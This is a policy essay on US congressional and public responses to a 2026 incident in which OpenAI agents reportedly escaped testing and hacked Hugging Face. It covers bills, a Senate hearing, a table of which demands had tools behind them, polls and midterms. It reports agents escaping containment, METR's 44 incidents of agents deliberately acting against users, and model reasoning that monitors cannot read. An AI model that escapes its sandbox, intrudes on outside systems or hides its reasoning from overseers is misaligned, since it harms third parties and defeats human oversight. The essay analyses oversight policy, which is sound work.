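The first bills came on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and bills that appear this quickly usually draw on existing ideas. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let federal authorities halt a model. Six House members from both parties proposed a separate bill to require independent security audits by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department.

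On July 31, the advocacy group Public Citizen's open letter *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) asked Congress for an immediate investigation and complained that frontier developers had no binding safety standards to follow. By August 11, according to Stanciuc's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), 51 House Democrats had called for hearings and signed letters to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose agents had also escaped a test environment.

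House Democrats also wanted OpenAI's logs of the incident. OpenAI replied on August 31 without them, and Representative Casar's office called the response "insufficient" in a follow-up letter. OpenAI also told the House members that it was building a way to shut down its AI systems automatically, according to Constantin's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). Constantin adds that since August the EU has been able to order a model off its market.

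On September 10, Republican Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation and gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions. The same day, Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess its models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026) also describes a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders announced that week, with Representative Greg Casar as its House sponsor. The bill would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. OpenAI said it had conducted an extensive investigation of its own and published a detailed report.

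Hawley's hearing took place on September 30. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists METR's president, Chris Painter, and Apollo Research's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, among the witnesses. In his written testimony, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter stresses that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to attend. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before.

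Hawley wanted developers to be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, supported strict liability, under which an injured person would not have to prove that a developer was careless. He said that criminal laws on hacking often require proof of intent, which is hard to apply to a machine. Hobbhahn asked for evaluators to work inside companies while the companies develop models and use them internally.

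The senators disagreed mostly about China. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that several Republicans feared restrictions would let China catch up, while Democrats wanted mandatory standards. Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China would let AI agents operate without restraint, given how heavily it censors its internet (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

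The White House chose a voluntary approach. The day before the hearing, AI executives signed a commitment to safety measures that included "layers of controls and audits." President Trump called the commitment "morally binding." The same day, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California. It asked for a court order to keep the company's agents out of other people's computers but did not seek damages. OpenAI said the suit had no merit.

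At the end of October, 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to keep its models paused until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

### Three federal proposals

By December 4, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would leave stronger state laws in place. None had become law.

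The proposals differ in how much they would require. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models unintentionally harm third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

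The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what witnesses asked for at Hawley's hearing. It would also have been the most relevant to the Hugging Face breach, which involved an unreleased OpenAI model and occurred during internal testing. A rule that applies only at release, like the voluntary process that followed the Mythos alarm, would not yet have covered that model.

### Which demands had tools behind them

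The table lists the main demands in order and says whether a deployable tool existed.

| When | Demand | Was a tool ready? |
|---|---|---|
| April to June | Test models for dangerous hacking skills before release | Partly. Testers could examine a few models, but not all of them, and had no agreed limit |
| July 23 | Let the government halt a model | Partly. An owner can cut the power, but OpenAI was still building automated shutdown |
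| July 23 | Audits by accredited security auditors | Partly. Auditors existed, but accreditation did not |
| Late July | Independent investigations of serious incidents | Partly. METR and Redwood carried out a short one with OpenAI's consent |
| August | Release OpenAI's logs | Yes. OpenAI needed no new tool to hand over records |
| Early September | Pause advanced development | No. Methods for detecting secret training were prototypes |
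| September 29 | Make developers liable for reckless design | None needed to pass the law, though courts would need good records |
| September 30 | Monitor reasoning that people cannot read | No |
| By December 4 | FRONTIER Act: federal evaluations | Partly, as for Mythos |
| By December 4 | MONITOR Act: approval before release | Partly. Regulators would also need a passing standard |
| By December 4 | SAFE AI Act: evaluators inside companies | Mostly. METR and others had done similar work, but few people were qualified |
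| By December 4 | SAFE AI Act: limits on how fast capabilities grow | No. Developers had only begun to compare possible measures |

Having a tool made little difference to which demands succeeded. The House members who wanted the logs needed no new technology to get them, but OpenAI still withheld the logs. The members lacked a subpoena, and the majority party controls subpoenas. The researchers from METR and Redwood had a workable method but no right to use it for longer than six days or on data from other weeks.

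The Mythos alarm gives more support to the argument for building safety tools first. The government had the power to restrict models and used it, but without a recognized test it had no careful way to decide which ones to restrict. A tested evaluation with a clear threshold might have led to a narrower order, or at least given Anthropic something specific to fix.

The tools needed to meet the demand for monitoring may be getting worse. Investigators rely heavily on the reasoning that a model writes down as it works. Hobbhahn told senators that researchers had already seen reasoning that people could not fully understand, and that nobody had a reliable way to monitor it. He said that training another model to translate it was possible but "very brittle." Blumenthal also raised the concern in his letter that technical changes in OpenAI's next model would make an investigation like METR's harder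 to repeat. A law requiring developers to keep the reasoning readable could therefore be more useful than a new monitoring tool, though it might make their models slower or less capable.

Efforts to count AI incidents are further along. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor that collects AI incidents from news reports, so it misses any that don't reach the news. Its entry on these cases is *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026). METR documented 44 incidents in May 2026 in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It was able to do this because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had agreed to share nonpublic information. Senator Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, worried that many incidents are never reported. Congress could fix much of this by making incident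 reporting mandatory and providing a form for it.

Almost all the demands after the breach came from Americans and concerned American law. That fits the Chatham House study's prediction that international agreement will come mainly when a crisis hurts all the major powers at once. In this case, one American company's agents had broken into another company's systems, which gave China little reason to feel threatened.

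### Public concern and the midterm elections

Most Americans were worried about AI in the autumn of 2026. In October, an AP-NORC poll found that 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while only 8% said it was developing too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In September, 73% told Quinnipiac that they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data includes that figure in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, which compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each.

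None of these figures shows that the Mythos alarm or the Hugging Face breach caused the concern. To establish that, a pollster would have to ask the same question before and after each event. People may also say they are very concerned about AI when a pollster raises it, but vote based on other issues, such as grocery prices.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes AI as a newly prominent campaign issue, but the candidates it covers talked about lost jobs, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. None of these problems involves escaped agents. A Congress that listened to voters might well start with children's use of chatbots, and most of the tools in the table would be useless for that.

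Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* argued that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It argued that strong legislation had still become much more likely, partly because campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. Members of Congress may care more about these groups' results than about the polls, since the results suggest that members can vote for regulation without losing their seats.

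President Trump would still have to sign any bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Unless he changes his position, a bill therefore needs Republican support. Hawley provides some, but most of the other Republicans at the September hearing were closer to the White House's position.

Some of the AI legislation that advanced after the incidents was coming regardless of the public alarm. California's legislature passed SB 813, its law on independent verifiers, within days of METR's report, but the bill had been moving since early 2025. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* discusses the report and the bill together. The AI measures closest to passing Congress in December were the chip export controls in the defense bill, which advanced because of a smuggling scandal.

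### Rushed rules and fading attention

In *The Political Economy of Crisis Management* (2004), which the Chatham House study also cites, the economist Roger Congleton argues that surprise and urgency make policy mistakes more likely. The Mythos ban looks like an example. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also fear that if civilian agencies aren't ready for the next alarm, intelligence agencies will take over, evaluate models in secret, and clamp down on open models for lack of another way to make them safe.

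Another danger has been called "governance by streetlight", in which officials act on whatever they happen to hear about and anything a developer conceals stays unregulated. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach and let outsiders in, it faced a Senate investigation, a lawsuit and months of hostile letters. It deserved hard questions, but a rival with a similar secret, or a company that finds a dangerous ability in its next model, could decide that it is safer to say nothing. Voluntary disclosure will remain unreliable until the penalty for hiding an incident is clearly worse than the consequences of reporting it.

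Slower lawmaking reduces the risk of mistakes but gives public attention more time to fade. Congress passed its train control law less than three weeks after the Chatsworth crash, but the bill was already well advanced before the crash. On December 4, 2026, the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft, 136 days after OpenAI's disclosure. Congress has a poor record with technology in general. In 2024, a bipartisan group of senators recommended at least $32 billion for AI development and safeguards, but there was little follow-up. A bipartisan bill on children's online safety has stalled repeatedly.

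Hawley's investigation also depends on who runs the subcommittee, which will change when Democrats take over the Senate in January 2027. Kim has asked similar questions and could continue the investigation. House Democrats who could only write letters in August will be able to issue subpoenas, so the change of power may help keep attention on an old incident.

The 18-month delay in the SAFE AI Act would help people who build safety tools. If Congress passed the act in mid-2027, most of its measures would take effect around the end of 2028. That would leave enough time to train evaluators and agree on some tests, but probably not to invent a reliable way to monitor reasoning that nobody can read. Public interest would also have to last through the delay, because companies that were not ready would ask for more time, as the railroads did.

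### The temptation to welcome disasters

Anyone who believes that only a crisis will produce good rules has a reason to hope for one. Wilkinson and colleagues say that crises are not desirable. The phrase "warning shot", which Hobbhahn used at the hearing, is riskier because it implies that an incident is useful. People who think of incidents this way could easily start to welcome them or exaggerate how bad they were.

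Hoping for a disaster would be a mistake even for someone who cared only about policy. COVID-19 killed millions of people but led to few lasting international institutions. In the study of 85 countries, worse disasters did not generally lead to better policies. A catastrophe could just as easily lead to secret military control of AI, or to a ban on the wrong thing. Advocates who seem to be waiting for a disaster will also find it harder to persuade people that they want to prevent one.

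Learning more from small incidents is better than waiting for a large one. Since 1976, US pilots have been able to report mistakes and near misses in confidence to a program run by NASA, and aviation authorities use the reports to find hazards before they cause a crash. AI developers had at least 44 incidents to learn from before anyone broke into Hugging Face. If developers had been required to report them, and investigators had had the power to follow up the worst, Congress would have had much of the same evidence with far less harm to the victims.
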